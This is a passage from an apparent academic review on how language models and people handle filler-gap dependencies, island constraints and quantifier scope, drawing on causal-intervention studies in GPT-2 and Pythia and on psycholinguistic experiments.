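The wh-effects have the right signs in every model, so the models learned something about fillers and gaps even from 10 million words. The last column is less conclusive, because "whether" might make the next words harder to predict even without a filler. The full difference-in-differences controls for this. On that measure, the smaller GPT-2 model had not reliably learned the filler-gap dependency in any construction, and BabbleGPT showed no wh-island effect. The larger GPT-2 model showed one only when the researchers averaged surprisal over the whole embedded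 clause.

Yang and colleagues describe this study as showing that models trained on 10 to 100 million words fail to acquire wh-islands and adjunct islands, which is too strong for wh-islands at 100 million words. A model trained on that much text did show a wh-island effect when training stopped after five or six passes through the text, but the effect was fragile. It disappeared when Chang and colleagues trained the same model for 15 passes and returned after 20.

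The model did worse on adjunct islands, showing almost no sign of the constraint even though the larger training set contained about 20,000 adjunct clauses. Adding another 100 acceptable sentences with adjunct clauses produced a partial improvement. This increased the number of such clauses by only 0.5%, so the improvement could easily be due to ordinary variation between training runs.

Chang and colleagues took the failures as support for innate learning biases in people. The limitations they list give good reason to doubt this conclusion. They tested only one network design, tried few training settings, and used text without intonation or any connection to the world. A model that gains and loses a constraint with a few extra passes through the text is also a poor guide to what general-purpose learners can do.

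The two studies used the same basic network design and similar text, so they probably disagree mainly because their tests differ. For adjuncts, PoSH-Bench compares "Who did he trust _ after seeing Jack?" with "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing _?" A model can choose correctly because sentences rarely end with a word like "seeing", and the 5-gram model's score of 80.4% suggests that such clues are enough for most of these pairs. Chang and colleagues measured whether an island reduces the filler's influence, and local clues alone cannot explain such a reduction.

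Neither study provides a counterexample to the fourth premise for wh-islands. At 10 million words, the high scores come from pairs that a model can judge without using the filler. At 100 million, one model passed a valid test on one measure, but it was trained on more text than a five-year-old has heard, by most estimates. *Filling in the Mechanisms* examined the inner workings of a model trained at a similar scale but did not test islands. Yang and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could run the missing comparison between sentences with and without a filler on the models trained on 30 and 50 million words.

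## Tracing the mechanism inside a model

Two models can give "yesterday" the same probability in every test sentence for different reasons. One might track an unfilled gap the same way in every construction, while the other might have learned questions, relative clauses and clefts separately. Probabilities alone don't show which mechanism a model uses, and retraining experiments have given mixed results. Researchers have therefore begun to change a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence, to find which parts of that activity cause it to predict a gap.

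### Why correct answers are not enough

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and should answer "true" only if both are true. It computes two internal values,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

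and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

h₁ and h₂ do not store the first and second inputs respectively, but the network's ordinary outputs could never show this. To test whether they do, we can run the network on (0, 1) with h₁ replaced by its value from a run on (1, 1). If h₁ stored the first input, the output would now be "true". But h₁ + h₂ is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false".

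The network does store the first input, x₁, but as a mixture of the two values, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂. Replacing that mixture raises the sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true". A language model has hundreds or thousands of internal values at each word, too many for anyone to find the right mixture by inspection. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, looks for it automatically.

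### Swapping in a filler

To use the method on fillers, researchers start with two sentences that differ only in whether they contain one:

- base: "I know that the man liked", where the next word should be an object such as "him"
- source: "I know who the man liked", where a full stop can follow

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record its internal values at the same word and layer, for example at "man". Call the two lists of values b and s.
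2. Choose a direction a, a list of weights (scaled to length 1) that defines one mixture of those values.
3. Replace b with b + (s·a − b·a)a. Here s·a and b·a are the amounts of the mixture in the source and the base. The base now has the source's amount, and everything at right angles to a stays the same.
4. Let the model finish processing the base sentence, and check whether it now predicts a full stop.

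The search starts with a random direction and adjusts it over a few hundred sentence pairs to make the source's continuation as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the direction on new sentences. "Man" is the same word in both sentences, so if a swap there produces a full stop after "liked", the activity at "man" must contain some information about the earlier "who".

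Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, introduced the usual measure of success:

odds score = log [P("him") / P(".")] before the swap + log [P(".") / P("him")] after it

For example, suppose "him" is 20 times as probable as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is 10 times as probable as "him" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 200, so the score is 5.3 using natural logarithms. A score of zero means that the swap had no effect.

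### Checking what the search has found

Distributed alignment search is designed to change the model's prediction, so a high score is less impressive than it sounds. Arora and colleagues tested the method on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia, a family of open models, and found that it could produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. They compared it with a linear probe, which finds a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of sentence without trying to change the prediction. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the search had an average odds score of 9.95 and the probe 3.42. After an adjustment for how well each method learned arbitrary pairings, the search scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. The probe also had the higher adjusted score in every other model with at least 160 million parameters.

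Later work on islands uses a control with flipped labels. Researchers repeat the search on the same sentence pairs but swap the expected continuations, so that the sentence with a filler is matched with an object and the sentence without a filler is matched with a gap. They then subtract the control's odds score from the original score. If the search does equally well with the wrong labels, the difference is zero, and the direction it found shows only that the model's activity differs between the two kinds of sentence.

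### One mechanism for seven constructions?

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald asked whether a direction learned from one construction would also work in others. They tested Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and got similar results from all three. The last column of the table gives the number of examples in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

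| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
| question after "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308, with "wonder" |
| question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | 308, with "know" |
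| main-clause question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
| pseudocleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

The researchers trained directions on six filler-gap constructions and tested them on the seventh and on two unrelated tasks. The first task was choosing between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. The second was choosing between a full stop and "him" after verbs like "ran" and "liked", to check whether the directions simply made a full stop more likely. In sentences with one clause, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on either task, at every word tested. The second task is a useful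 check mainly at the verb, because the sentences do not differ in any relevant way before it.

This is better evidence of shared structure than the retraining experiments produced, though it comes from larger models trained on much more text. But the sharing was only partial. Directions worked better when the fillers in the two sentences were both people ("who") or both things ("what"), even within a single construction. Syntactic theories do not usually treat that difference as relevant to the dependency.

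Rare constructions tended to benefit most from directions learned from other constructions, as if the model relied on what it had learned from common ones. However, relative clauses helped the others little despite being the most common, and topicalization gained little despite being rare. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences. This is plausible, but with so few constructions it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the results.

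Distance also mattered. Directions from one-clause sentences worked at the start of sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", lost much of their effect at "said", and recovered by "liked". The model evidently still represents the filler at "said", but in a different way, since directions trained on two-clause sentences did transfer between constructions.

### When the mechanism develops

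In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Atrey Desai and Sathvik Nair repeated part of this experiment with a child-scale amount of training text. They examined 19 versions of a GPT-2-style model trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM collection, saved after between 1 million and 100 million tokens of training. They tested main-clause questions and topicalization, which hardly ever occurs in speech to children.

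| Direction learned from | Tested on | Odds score at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| questions | questions | 10.56 |
| topicalization | topicalization | 9.79 |
| topicalization | questions | 7.82 |
| questions | topicalization | 6.21 |

Scores were close to zero after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million. They rose above 8 only after about 50 million, which is more words than a five-year-old has heard by most estimates. Directions found in one construction also worked in another, but less well. Desai and Nair had expected transfer from questions to topicalization to be stronger than the reverse, because questions are much more common, but they found the opposite. Results from further training, up to ten passes through the text, did not settle which way transfer is stronger.

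Children show signs of representing filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, so Desai and Nair concluded that the model needs far more language than a child does and that models of acquisition need biases specific to language. The model's delay is suggestive, but the comparison with children is rough. Desai and Nair separated weak from strong effects using average scores in Pythia models, and nobody knows what odds score would correspond to an infant's knowledge. The study also had no flipped-label control or unrelated task, so part of each score may reflect the power of the search method. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation could have affected the results, since both constructions end in a punctuation mark where the other sentences have an object. Even if the delay is real, it was found for the basic dependency and not for islands.

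### Gaps in coordinations that people accept

Ross's ban on gaps in only one part of a coordination has well-known exceptions. "What did Alex run to the store and buy _?" sounds fine, while "What does she like to drink gin and eat _?" does not. Fergus, Belluck and colleagues collected ratings for 46 such questions on a seven-point scale (*Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, 2025). Their experiments had 442 participants, and about 20 rated each item in each task.

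They proposed that "and" normally presents two things as equally important, but a question singles out one of them. This conflict should disappear when the two verbs describe a single complex event, such as a shopping trip. Questions did receive higher ratings when other participants judged that the corresponding statement described one event, or that its second half expressed the main idea.

These properties tend to occur together, often with a first verb that has no object, as in "run to the store", so it is hard to tell which one matters. *Combined Constructions Must be Compatible*, a follow-up by Fergus and Goldberg with 96 items and 615 participants, found that the effects of a single event and of the main idea remained after controlling for the first verb's lack of an object and the frequency of the first phrase. Fergus and Goldberg also changed the context while keeping the question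 the same. Ratings rose by about 0.25 points when the previous sentence emphasized what the question asked about, and fell by about 0.31 when it emphasized something in the other half. Differences in wording can't explain these changes, but the changes are small compared with the range between items, from 1.67 to 6.33.

### How models treat the same coordinations

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald used 33 of the original 46 coordinations, excluding those with a filler other than "what" or with words after the gap. They turned the 33 into embedded questions such as "I know what she looked down and saw _". They then calculated the four-sentence behavioural score for 25 models from five families, with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The correlation between a model's scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

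| Coordination | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Qwen2 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The filler had a much stronger effect in the coordinations that people accepted, so the models do not simply rule out all such gaps. Most models also gave the gap a higher probability than an object in the four coordinations that people liked best, but this was much less common in the four that people liked least.

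Boguraev and Mahowald then examined the three models in the table. They trained directions on questions without a coordination, such as "I saw what she got", and applied them to sentences such as "I saw what she went back and got". Swaps along these directions had larger effects in the coordinations where the model already predicted a gap more strongly. They concluded that models use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism in coordinations, and that islands block it to varying degrees.

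That correlation is partly built into the measures. Imagine a perfect swap, after which the model treats the "that" sentence exactly like the "what" sentence. Its odds score would be

log P(object | "that") − log P(gap | "that") + log P(gap | "what") − log P(object | "what")

The same four terms make up the behavioural score, so any swap that mostly succeeds will have a larger effect wherever "what" already had a larger effect. The more informative result is that directions learned from sentences without "and" worked in coordinations at all.

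To look for the blocking itself, the researchers chose eight coordinations that people and models accepted and eight that they rejected. They searched for directions that would make a model predict a gap after "I saw what she baked cookies and won", using activity from a sentence such as "I saw what she looked down and saw". The directions also worked on coordinations left out of the search. The positions of all 33 coordinations along these directions followed the models' behavioural scores and closely followed the human ratings. This is evidence that the difference inside the models is graded rather than a simple division into good and bad.

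It is less certain that the difference concerns islands. The first verb has no object in any of the eight accepted coordinations ("looked down", "woke up", "went home"), but it has one in all eight rejected coordinations ("baked cookies", "played soccer"). A direction that encoded only whether the first verb had an object would therefore separate the two groups perfectly. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. A better search would use coordinations that all have an object after the first verb but differ in how acceptable people find the gap. Changing only the context, as Fergus and Goldberg did, would be better still.

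### Two kinds of "and"

The directions had some effect even before the second verb, which suggested that the models were already using information from the first half of the sentence. Boguraev and Mahowald therefore examined a direction that worked well at the word "and" in the sixth layer of GPT-2. They measured where 100,000 short fragments of old books from Project Gutenberg fell along this direction.

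Fragments near the accepted end included "crept up and stolen" and "men look up and see", along with uses of "to" for a purpose. Those near the rejected end included "meat and bread" and "books and papers", along with uses of "or" and "nor". Boguraev and Mahowald hypothesize that the model represents "and" as a link between connected events when it accepts a gap, and as a purely logical conjunction when it doesn't. Ross had a related idea in 1967, when he derived "went to the store and bought" from "went to the store to buy". He treated the difference as one of grammatical structure, whereas Boguraev and Mahowald propose gradual differences in the meaning of "and".

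The fragments also suggest a simpler explanation. In many fragments at one end of the direction, "and" joins verbs, while in many at the other end it joins nouns, so the direction may partly reflect the type of word being joined. The researchers describe this analysis as qualitative and noisy, and they offer the hypothesis as something to test in people.

They suggest a priming experiment to test whether people process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him" than like "drank whiskey and ate". Some related evidence already comes from how English speakers use negation. They normally negate two separate things with "or", as in "She doesn't drink or smoke", but can use "and" for a single event, as in "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution". Fergus and Goldberg found that the more natural "and" sounded under negation, relative to "or", the better people rated a gap in the second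 half. This supports the idea that English speakers use "and" in two ways, though it doesn't show that they store two versions of the word.

### What a successful swap can hide

A swap can change a model's prediction through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* As an invented example, suppose a model has two internal values. The first is 0 without a filler and 4 with one, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second could change the prediction, but it is 0 with or without a filler. Neither value explains how the model handles fillers.

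The base sentence has the values (0, 0) and the source has (4, 0). Swapping along a direction that mixes the two values equally turns the base into (2, 2). The second value is now 2, although it was 0 in both original sentences, and the prediction changes. The search would count this as a success, even though the swap created a mechanism instead of revealing an existing one.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a task about names. The risk was greatest in a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each word separately, and lower in the combined output passed to the next layer. The experiments on seven constructions used the combined output. The experiments on coordinations also used the feed-forward part, and their results there need more caution. The flipped-label control should expose some false successes, because a dormant route that can push a prediction one way can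 often push it the other way too.

A real mechanism can also differ from the one researchers proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes distributed alignment search among the methods that start with a proposed algorithm and look for a matching pattern in the network. Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match between a language model and a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the model had stored the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Similarly, a direction that seems to represent "filler present" might record only that the sentence contained "who". Transfer to clefts, where the filler is a phrase such as "the boy", makes that explanation less likely, but the direction could still reflect a set of partly overlapping cues.

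So far, researchers have used these interventions on only one type of island, and not on wh-islands. They could train a direction on "that" clauses and apply it inside "whether" clauses to see if the filler information is missing there or is present but has no effect. The models were also small by current standards, and all the sentences were in English.

Even a correct account of a Transformer would not establish how people process the same sentences. The models in the coordination study differ among themselves, with swaps having strong effects from early in the sentence in GPT-2 but weak effects until the final verb in Pythia and Qwen2. Eye-tracking could show whether English readers adjust their expectation of a gap at "baked cookies" or only at "won", and so which pattern, if either, resembles theirs.

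## What limits quantifier scope

People reject sentences that violate island constraints. Limits on quantifier scope are harder to observe because the sentences are acceptable and only one reading is missing. "A reviewer thinks every play will fail this season" is good English, but it does not readily mean that for each play there is a possibly different reviewer who thinks it will fail. To explain this, generative linguists need both a rule that produces the readings and limits on that rule.

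### Quantifier raising

The standard rule, called quantifier raising, comes from May's (1978) thesis, *The grammar of quantification*. A quantified phrase moves to the front of a clause and leaves a variable in its old position. This resembles the movement that puts "what" at the front of a question, except that speakers still pronounce the quantified phrase where it started. According to Barker's (2026) review, *Scope*, quantifier raising is still the dominant account of scope by a wide margin.

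Both readings of "A student read every book" follow from the order in which the two phrases move. For surface scope, "every book" moves first and "a student" then moves above it:

1. [every book y [a student read y]]
2. [a student x [every book y [x read y]]]

The result means that there is a student x who, for every book y, read y. For inverse scope, the order is reversed:

1. [a student x [x read every book]]
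2. [every book y [a student x [x read y]]]

Now each book y has some student x who read it. (In 1985 May revised this step so that a single raised structure could support both readings.)

There are other reasons besides ambiguity to assume such a rule. The verb "read" relates one individual to another, but "every book" does not name an individual. Raising "every book" leaves a variable that the verb can combine with. Syrett and Lidz (2011), in *Competence, Performance, and the Locality of Quantifier Raising*, give another reason, using the sentence "Lola jumped over every frog that Dora did". "Did" stands for a missing verb phrase, which a hearer has to copy from earlier in the sentence. But that verb phrase, "jumped over every frog that Dora did", itself contains "did", so the copying would never end. If "every frog that Dora did" moves out first, only "jumped over y" remains to copy, and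 the sentence correctly means that Lola jumped over every frog that Dora jumped over.

### Where readings are missing

An unrestricted rule would produce many readings that speakers do not get. Potsdam, in *CP-Negation and the Domain of Quantifier Raising*, gives this pair:

- A reviewer attended every play this season.
- A reviewer thinks every play will fail this season.

The sentence with "attended" can describe a season in which different reviewers went to different plays. The one with "thinks" can't mean that the reviewers vary with the plays. Its embedded clause is finite, which means it has tense. Infinitives restrict scope less. "Someone asked everyone to leave" can mean that a different person asked each guest, while "Someone thought everyone left" can only mean that one person thought they had all left. Linguists have therefore usually treated finite clauses as scope islands.

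May derived this limit on quantifier scope from subjacency, Chomsky's ban on crossing two bounding nodes in one movement. In "John hissed that Smith liked every painting", "every painting" would have to cross both the lower S and the upper S to take scope over the whole sentence. A filler such as a question word can avoid this by stopping at the edge of the lower clause, but in May's account quantifiers cannot stop there, so they are more confined than fillers.

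Relative clauses seem to restrict both movement and quantifier scope. "There is a bone in every corner of the house" naturally means that each corner has a different bone. "There is a bone that is in every corner of the house" lacks that reading and describes a single bone that is impossibly in several places at once.

Verbs of giving and sending show a restriction within a single clause:

- Amy sent an article to every reviewer.
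- Amy sent a reviewer every article.

The version with "to" allows a different article for each reviewer. The double-object version, which has two objects and no preposition, means that a single reviewer received all the articles, and it can't mean that different articles went to different reviewers. Linguists call this frozen scope because the two phrases can only be interpreted in the order in which they appear.

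English speakers prefer surface scope even where both readings are available. In the standard descriptions of Mandarin and Japanese, this preference is close to a rule. Japanese normally puts the object between the subject and the verb, so its versions of "Someone loves everyone" have these literal orders:

- someone everyone loves
- everyone someone loves

When the subject comes first, the Japanese sentence means that one person loves everybody, and it can't mean that each person has a possibly different admirer. Moving the object to the front allows both readings, so Japanese objects can take wide scope. Barker acknowledges that research on scope has focused heavily on English and that only some of the patterns extend to other languages.

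Danny Fox proposed a further limit in 2000, based on sentences with a missing verb phrase:

- A woman watched every movie, and a man did too.
- A woman watched every movie, and Mary did too.

"A woman watched every movie, and a man did too" can mean that each movie had some woman who watched it and some man who watched it. If "Mary" replaces "a man", the first half can mean only that a single woman watched all the movies. Fox's economy condition allows a quantifier to take inverse scope only if this changes the circumstances in which the sentence is true. "Mary watched every movie" is true in the same circumstances whichever phrase has wide scope, so the condition rules out inverse scope there. The two halves must also have parallel scope, and both requirements are needed to rule out the inverse reading of the first half.

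### Indefinites that ignore the islands

Phrases with "a" or "some", called indefinites, do not obey the same restrictions as "every":

- Nobody believes the rumor that a student of mine was expelled.
- Nobody believes the rumor that every student of mine was expelled.

The speaker of the sentence with "a" may have one particular student in mind, as if the phrase had scope over the whole sentence. The sentence with "every" lacks the corresponding reading, that for each student, nobody believes the rumor about that student.

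Janet Fodor and Ivan Sag proposed in 1982 that an indefinite can either be an ordinary quantifier, which stays inside islands, or refer to a particular individual, much as a name does. A name has no scope, so an indefinite used this way doesn't need to move out of the island. Their proposal predicts only two readings, one with scope inside the island and one that looks like scope over everything. But "Each student read every paper that discussed some problem" has a third reading, in which each student chose a problem and read every paper about it. The problem varies with the student, so "some problem" isn't acting as a name, yet it has scope outside the relative clause.

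Tanya Reinhart's 1997 solution begins with an error that a simpler analysis would make. Suppose that someone says "If we invite a certain philosopher, Max will be annoyed". An analysis that moves only the existential quantifier and leaves "philosopher" behind gives

∃x ((philosopher(x) ∧ invite(x)) → annoyed(Max))

An "if" statement of this kind is true whenever its first part is false. Donald Duck is not a philosopher, so the formula is true whatever happens at the party. Reinhart used choice functions instead. A choice function f takes a set and returns one of its members, so f(philosopher) must be a philosopher:

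∃f (invite(f(philosopher)) → annoyed(Max))

This means that there is some way of picking a philosopher such that inviting that philosopher will annoy Max. The indefinite stays inside the "if" clause but has the effect of wide scope.

Reinhart also discussed "If three of my relatives die, I'll inherit a fortune". This can mean that there are three particular relatives whose deaths would together bring one fortune, but not that each of their deaths would bring a separate fortune. The choice of relatives can therefore have scope outside the "if" clause, while the distribution over them, which works like "every", stays inside.

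### Wh-islands as a conflict of scope

May tried to explain scope by limits on movement. Szabolcsi and Zwarts (1993), in *Weak Islands and an Algebraic Semantics for Scope Taking*, reversed the direction and explained some islands for fillers by limits on scope. Their starting point was the selectiveness of weak islands:

- Which man are you wondering whether to invite _?
- *How are you wondering whether to behave _?

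On their account, a violation arises when a question phrase has to take scope over another element, here "whether", but the question phrase's meaning does not permit this. They link each scope-taking element to an operation on the possible answers. "Not" requires a complement, the set of everything left over, and "every" requires an intersection, the set of things that several sets share. To answer "Who didn't Fido see?", one sets aside the people Fido saw and lists the rest. People are separate individuals, so both operations are possible. Manners and amounts can combine into larger ones, but they have no complements or intersections of this kind. "*How didn't you behave?" therefore has no definable answer, much as mist can't be counted as "six mists".

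The account also predicts that some acceptable questions will lack certain readings. "Which book did every student read?" can ask for the one book that all the students read. As Szabolcsi (2020) points out, "How much pain did every patient endure?" can't ask for the amount common to all the patients, which would be the pain of the patient who suffered least. It can only ask for each patient's amount, or for one amount if they all suffered equally. An element such as "every" therefore doesn't make a question unacceptable when another reading avoids the conflict. "Whether" allows no other reading, because "wonder" needs a question after it and the question word must take scope there.

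The theory covers only some wh-islands. The clearest cases are infinitival "whether" clauses, from which "which man" can be extracted but "how" cannot. The theory covers clauses that begin with "who" only for speakers who accept "Which man are you wondering who saw _?" Hungarian speakers accept the equivalent sentence, but Dutch speakers reject it, and Szabolcsi and Zwarts leave the explanation of such strong islands to syntax.

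Most of the sentences used to test language models are also outside the core of the theory. In "*What do you wonder whether John bought _?", the filler ranges over things someone could buy, which are individuals. The theory can explain the low ratings only if hearers don't readily take a bare "what" to range over separate, known items. That would fit the improvement with "which car", but the meaning of "whether" would then explain only part of the island effect.

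### Measuring which reading people get

Researchers can't ask people to rate a reading without explaining it first, so they usually infer people's readings from a second task. Kurtzman and MacDonald (1988), in *Interpretation of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, showed 24 students an ambiguous sentence such as "Every kid climbed a tree", followed by either "The tree was full of apples" or "The trees were full of apples". The students pressed a key to say whether the second sentence was compatible with the first. Half of the ambiguous sentences had the order "A kid climbed every tree" and were followed by a sentence about "the kid" or "the kids". Results are given as percentages of "yes" answers.

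| First sentence | Second sentence | Action verbs ("climbed") | Perception verbs ("saw") |
|---|---|---|---|
| every … a | singular ("the tree") | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| every … a | plural ("the trees") | 81.3 | 72.9 |
| a … every | singular ("the kid") | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| a … every | plural ("the kids") | 14.5 | 14.5 |

People clearly preferred surface scope. The last row is the best measure of inverse scope, because "the kids" fits "A kid climbed every tree" only on the inverse reading. People accepted "the kids" there about one time in seven, although linguists regard the inverse reading as grammatical. The low score for "the tree" does not measure inverse scope. If every kid climbed a tree, they may all have climbed the same one, so "the tree" fits both readings.

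The verbs mattered too, since several people can easily see the same object. *Interpreting Quantifier Scope Ambiguity* (Dwivedi, 2013) found even larger differences between individual sentences. Nearly everyone chose the plural after "Every kid climbed a tree", but only about half did after "Every jeweller appraised a diamond". The average rate of plural choices doesn't show this variation. Dwivedi gives it as 77% for Kurtzman and MacDonald's longer paper, *Resolution of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (1993), and later studies found 74% and 75%. Other experiments did not find a general preference for surface scope, perhaps because they mixed sentences with different biases. Dwivedi's reading-time experiments suggest that people may leave scope unresolved unless a question forces them to resolve it.

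Anderson (2004), in *The Structure and Real-Time Comprehension of Quantifier Scope Ambiguity*, found that inverse scope makes sentences harder to read even when the context supports it. A low rate of inverse readings is therefore weak evidence that the grammar bans them. It also makes scope islands hard to detect from acceptance rates, because if people accept a permitted inverse reading only 14.5% of the time, a finite clause can't lower that rate by much.

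### Adults, children and finite clauses

Syrett and Lidz avoided this problem by using sentences with a missing verb phrase, in which the wider reading changes what "did" stands for. In one of their stories, Kermit has driven his red cars but wants to drive his black ones. Miss Piggy then says which cars she wants to drive, and a puppet says "Miss Piggy wanted to drive every car that Kermit did". If she chooses the red cars, the puppet is right only if "did" means "drove". If she chooses the black ones, the puppet is right only if "did" means "wanted to drive", which requires "every car that Kermit did" to move above "wanted".

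A second experiment put the quantifier in a finite clause, as in "Clifford said that Goofy read every book that Scooby did". The wider reading compares what Clifford said with what Scooby said. Each experiment tested 24 four-year-olds. The infinitive experiment also tested 30 adults, and the finite-clause experiment tested 24. Every participant judged four test sentences. The table gives the percentage who said the puppet was right.

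| Clause | Reading that the story made true | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinitive | "drove" | 46 | 68 |
| infinitive | "wanted to drive" | 38 | 50 |
| finite | "read" | 35 | 88 |
| finite | "said that Goofy read" | 27 | 19 |

For adults, the finite clause reduced acceptance of the wider reading from 50% to 19%. Eight of the 24 adults still accepted it at least once, four of them at least half the time. When asked why, they gave explanations that fit this reading, such as that Miss Piggy had agreed with Kermit's guess.

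The evidence from children is less clear. They accepted the wider reading of finite clauses only 27% of the time when the story made it true. When the narrower reading was true, they still rejected the puppet's statement 65% of the time, and Syrett and Lidz also took this as a sign that the children had the wider reading in mind. But the children rejected most of the infinitive sentences as well, so some may have had trouble with the task. Their explanations are better evidence, since 14 of the 26 that clearly indicated one reading of a finite clause indicated the wider one.

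Syrett and Lidz suggest that the grammar lets quantifiers move out of finite clauses, and that adults rarely get the resulting reading because they search back through the sentence and stop at the nearest suitable verb phrase. This would also avoid a version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus problem, since it is hard to see how children who started with extra readings would learn to exclude them. However, the experiments don't rule out a grammatical limit, because some speakers may get the wider reading by some means other than quantifier raising.

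### Are finite clauses islands at all?

Barker (2021), in *Rethinking scope islands*, argues that the generalisation was wrong from the start. The claim about relative clauses came from two sentences that Robert Rodman discussed in 1976. May's evidence for finite clauses consisted of 11 sentences, several of which contained indefinites, and the relevant verbs in most of the others expressed attitudes or speech, such as "hiss" and "grieve". Other sentences allow "every" or "each" to take scope outside a finite clause:

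- A student made sure that every invited speaker had a ride.
- Someone needs to clean the room after each guest has left.
- You can see the grade that every person got.

A different student may have looked after each speaker, a different person may clean up after each guest, and each person may have got a different grade. The examples with "after" and "that every person got" are especially strong evidence against the idea that the same boundaries restrict scope and movement, because adjuncts and relative clauses are among the strongest islands for fillers. Fillers also move easily out of "think" clauses, even though "every" cannot take scope outside them. Barker concludes that the limits on scope and the limits on movement are essentially independent.

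Some of these examples have other explanations. Fox and Uli Sauerland argued in 1996 that "In general, a guide ensures that every tour to the Louvre is fun" only seems to have inverse scope. "In general" makes the sentence about many typical occasions, and each occasion could have its own guide. But their account doesn't explain "A student made sure …", which describes a single past event. The relative-clause examples mostly begin with "the", as in "the grade", and often have "each". Because "each" takes wide scope more readily than "every", and because of the difference in article, these examples don't establish that Rodman's sentence about the bone has the missing reading.

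Barker proposes that the embedding verb and the quantifier together determine whether the quantifier can take scope outside the embedded clause. A table by Gotham (2021) shows the pattern, with "yes" for combinations that allow this.

| Embedding verb | "a prisoner" | "every prisoner" | "no prisoner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| think | yes | no | no |
| ensure | yes | yes | no |

"An accomplice ensured that no prisoner escaped", for instance, doesn't mean that no prisoner had an accomplice who ensured his escape. The quantifiers that "ensure" confines are a subset of those that "think" confines. Barker proposes that for any two scope islands, the quantifiers confined by one are a subset of those confined by the other. A verb that confined "a" but not "every" would refute this proposal. Barker acknowledges that the proposal, even if correct, describes the pattern without explaining it.

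Susi Wurmbrand proposed an alternative in 2018 in which no clause is an absolute scope island. Each movement of a quantifier takes effort, and leaving an embedded clause requires an extra movement. Wurmbrand cites a 2015 rating study by Tanaka, in which readings where a quantifier took scope outside its clause were "marginal at best". Most of Tanaka's sentences used verbs like "think" and "claim", and those with "make sure" had the highest average ratings. Wurmbrand's theory could explain why some adults accepted the wider reading of "said", but effort alone can't explain why "made sure" is more permissive than "thought" when the clauses have the same structure.

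The most reliable test of scope is therefore a comparison between matched sentences. "Every" should take scope over the subject less readily after "thought that" than after "made sure that" or in an infinitive after "asked". It should also take scope over "a reviewer" in "sent a reviewer every article" less readily than over "an article" in "sent an article to every reviewer". Each comparison needs a plausible situation in which only the inverse reading is true, because plausibility can affect the answer as much as grammar does. A model that allows a different student for each speaker in "A student made sure that every invited speaker had a ride" is not making a mistake, even though it breaks the traditional rule that "every" cannot take scope outside a finite clause.

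## Testing models on quantifier scope

Island tests compare sentences that differ in a word or two. Quantifier scope offers no such comparison, because both readings of "A student read every book" have the same words. If we treat the reading as a hidden choice behind the sentence, then

P(sentence) = P(sentence, surface scope) + P(sentence, inverse scope)

and researchers can observe only the total. Two models could give the sentence the same probability even if the inverse reading contributed half of it in one and nothing in the other. Researchers therefore have to infer the reading from something else, such as the sentence a model expects next, its answer to a question, its paraphrase, or its internal activity.

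### Inferring scope from the next sentence

"The student was tired" is a natural continuation of "A student read every book" on the surface reading. "The students were tired" fits only the inverse reading, on which different students may have read different books. The invented figures below show the surprisal of each continuation, in bits, after the ambiguous sentence and after two unambiguous sentences.

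| First sentence | "The student was tired" | "The students were tired" | Preference for singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student read every book. | 18 | 23 | 5 |
| The same student read every book. | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| A different student read each book. | 20 | 22 | 2 |

After the ambiguous sentence, the singular continuation is 5 bits less surprising than the plural, which makes it 32 times more probable. A preference for surface scope could explain this, but so could two other advantages of the singular. "A student" is singular, so a model that has learned only that writers repeat nouns in the same form will give "The student" a higher probability. And someone who has read every book has more reason to be tired than students who have read one each. A continuation about comparing notes would favour the plural for an equally irrelevant reason.

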